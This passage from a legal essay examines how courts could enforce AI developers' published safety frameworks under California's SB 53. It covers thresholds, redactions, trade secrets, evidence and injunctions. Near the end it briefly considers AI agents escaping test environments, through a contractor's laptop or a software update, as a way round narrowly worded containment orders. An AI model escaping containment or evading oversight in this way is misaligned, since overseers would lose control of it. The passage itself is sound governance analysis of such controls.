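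The court's reasoning required little knowledge of biology. Japan had not adequately explained how it chose its sample sizes, and it had hardly examined whether it could get some of the data without killing whales. It also kept the same objectives and targets even though its whalers took only 18 fin whales and no humpbacks over the first seven seasons, which suggested that the research did not depend on meeting those targets. Judge Owada, one of the dissenters, questioned where his colleagues had found their reasonableness test, since the treaty does not contain one.

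A judge could examine a developer's evaluations in the same way. Suppose a company says it will run a trial with 200 volunteers to find out whether a model helps novices with laboratory work. It stops after 12 volunteers, announces that the model is below High, and cannot explain why 12 were enough. The judge could find the trial inadequate for its stated purpose without deciding what High means. If the framework commits the company to adequate testing, or to a judgment based on all the evidence, that finding may be enough to prove a breach. It would not prove that the model had reached High, just as the ruling against Japan did not establish how many whales a proper program would need.

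The precedent is persuasive but not binding in an American court. It came from an international tribunal interpreting a treaty, and Japan had accepted that tribunal's authority. It is mainly useful as an example of method, because the judges could decide the case by comparing what Japan said it was doing with what it did.

### Numbers, capabilities and acceptable risk

Developers use numbers, descriptions of capability and evaluative standards, and the cases affect each of these differently.

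Numbers are the safest terms for a claimant, but *Teva* shows that even a number can be unclear. Suppose a framework requires stricter security once a model "solves 50 percent" of a set of hacking tasks. The model solves 40 percent with one attempt at each task and 70 percent with ten. Unless the framework specifies how many attempts are allowed, its threshold is as incomplete as the kilodalton figure in *Teva*. A court would look at how the developer had scored its earlier models and would probably find an answer there.

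Courts also apply technical terms when doing so undermines the statute. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, describes a 1992 statute that made the makers of digital recorders pay royalties. Its definition of a "digital musical recording" left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive. When the record industry sued the maker of an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court applied the definition and held that the statute didn't cover the player, while acknowledging that this would largely destroy the statute. The wording was clear enough to apply, but Congress had described the wrong thing. For a claimant who relies on a numerical threshold, a threshold that measures the wrong thing is a greater danger than an unclear one, because a very dangerous model might still score below it.

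Descriptions such as "novice" and "reasonably hardened targets" are like "kosher" in *Hygrade*, in that specialists can apply them in most cases but will disagree about some. A model that cannot find a published flaw in an unprotected machine is below OpenAI's High threshold in cybersecurity on any reading, and one that regularly takes over well-defended bank networks without help is at least at High. If a model falls between these two, the judge will need experts, and an appeal court may disagree with the result. That does not make the term meaningless, and a claimant who cannot show that the model reaches the threshold loses for lack of proof.

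The developers' argument has real force against "sufficiently minimize" and "acceptable." The two experts in *LabMD* could give almost the same testimony about either phrase. OpenAI's framework gives a court somewhat more guidance than the FTC's order did, because it defines severe harm and includes examples of safeguards and of ways to test them. Even so, if two competent specialists defend different sets of safeguards, a judge will probably find no breach. The standard would have legal effect mainly in extreme cases, for example if a company released a High model with no filters, or knew that a published jailbreak defeated all its safeguards and left it unfixed for a month. *Motorola* supports liability in those cases, and *LabMD* does not rule it out.

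Suppose a developer's framework promises to test every new model on a named benchmark, to treat a model as High if it gives novices meaningful help, and to keep the remaining risk acceptable. The developer skips the benchmark, the model turns out to be somewhat helpful to biology students, and outside researchers think the safeguards are mediocre. The attorney general should win the benchmark claim fairly easily. The claim about novices would depend on expert testimony, and the claim about acceptable risk would probably fail. A judge could reach all three results in one opinion, and has no reason to dismiss the whole case because one promise is too vague.

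### Redactions and trade secrets

A term can be clear to the company but redacted from the version the public sees. Under subdivision (f) of section 22757.12, as Public.Law reproduces it, a developer may redact the documents it publishes where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

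The subdivision covers every document a developer publishes to comply with the section, including the framework itself. A company could therefore publish a commitment to tighten security when a model scores above a blacked-out figure on an unnamed test. The redaction would not make the threshold indefinite, since a judge could order the company to produce the full text and read the number. But an informed outsider cannot have understood a passage that no outsider could see, so a court deciding whose understanding counts would have more reason to look at how the company's own staff used it.

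Redactions must be "necessary", and a court can review whether they are. A framework that redacted every threshold would hardly satisfy the duty to publish it "clearly and conspicuously". A developer would have a good argument for hiding the details of a test on pathogens, because publishing the questions could help people who want to cause harm and would let other developers train their models on the answers, but a weaker one for hiding the score that triggers its safeguards.

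Section 1060 of California's Evidence Code lets the owner of a trade secret refuse to disclose it, unless the refusal would conceal fraud or otherwise cause injustice. In *Bridgestone/Firestone v. Superior Court* (1992), the plaintiffs in a tire accident case demanded the company's rubber formulas. A California appeal court held that they first had to show why they needed the formulas to prove their case, and that they had not done so. Under that test, the attorney general should be able to get the evaluation records for the model in dispute, because nothing else would show whether it crossed a threshold. A demand for the developer's entire training recipe would be harder to justify.

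Judges can also limit who sees the evidence, often by letting only the lawyers and experts read sensitive documents. California's court rules allow a judge to seal records if an overriding interest outweighs the public's right to see them. These limits protect the developer without stopping the case, but if the key passages of a ruling on High capability are sealed, other developers and later judges will learn little from it.

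### Who can get the evidence

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle for private claimants than for the state. The attorney general can issue subpoenas before suing, and large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A customer or shareholder normally has to file a complaint first, and federal law generally bars investors in securities-fraud suits from demanding documents until the complaint has survived a motion to dismiss. Private claimants therefore need enough facts to support a complaint before they can use the court to obtain more. Many of these cases will depend on leaks, whistleblowers and published incident reports.

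The hot dog buyers had a related problem because they admitted that no consumer could tell whether a particular package was kosher. Suppose a developer leaves a promised safeguard off a fifth of its servers, and its customers cannot tell which servers handled their requests. A customer who sued in federal court over the price paid for that safeguard might fail as the hot dog buyers did, even if a leaked memo proved the practice. The attorney general could use the same memo to show that the developer had broken its framework, without tracing any customer's requests.

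California generally gives the state one year to sue for a statutory penalty, and SB 53 does not clearly provide a longer period. A developer must keep redacted material for five years, so it would probably still exist when the state learned of a breach, but the deadline for penalties might have passed by then. The state could then sue under the Unfair Competition Law, which allows four years but has much smaller penalties.

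### Writing an order that a court can enforce

To impose a penalty, a court only has to judge past conduct. An injunction, which the state seeks in its suit against OpenAI, must specify what the company has to do in the future, and *LabMD* is a serious obstacle to that. The decision does not bind California's courts, but they also require an injunction to be clear enough for the defendant to know how to obey it. An order to "test models in a secure environment" would invite the same dispute between experts.

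The state could instead ask for an order that covers specific acts. For example, the order could forbid OpenAI from running cyber evaluations of a High model on any machine with a route to the public internet, require a named team to review alerts within an hour, and require a report to the attorney general within a day if an agent leaves its test environment. An engineer could check compliance with each term from logs, and a judge could rule on it without deciding what "secure" means in general.

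But specific orders go out of date, and in AI that could happen within months. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* gives an older example. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed missiles that came down before completing a full circle of the earth, so they were never technically in orbit. Likewise, a developer might comply exactly with an order about machines connected to the internet while its models got out another way, through a contractor's laptop or a software update.

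A court can deal with this by modifying its order. Tjoflat objected to judges adding requirements while deciding whether to punish a company for breaking the old ones, but he accepted that a party can openly ask for a modification if the other side has notice and a chance to respond. A California judge could schedule reviews of the order in advance, perhaps every six months, and have a neutral expert report on whether the listed measures still work. OpenAI would then always know exactly what it had to do.
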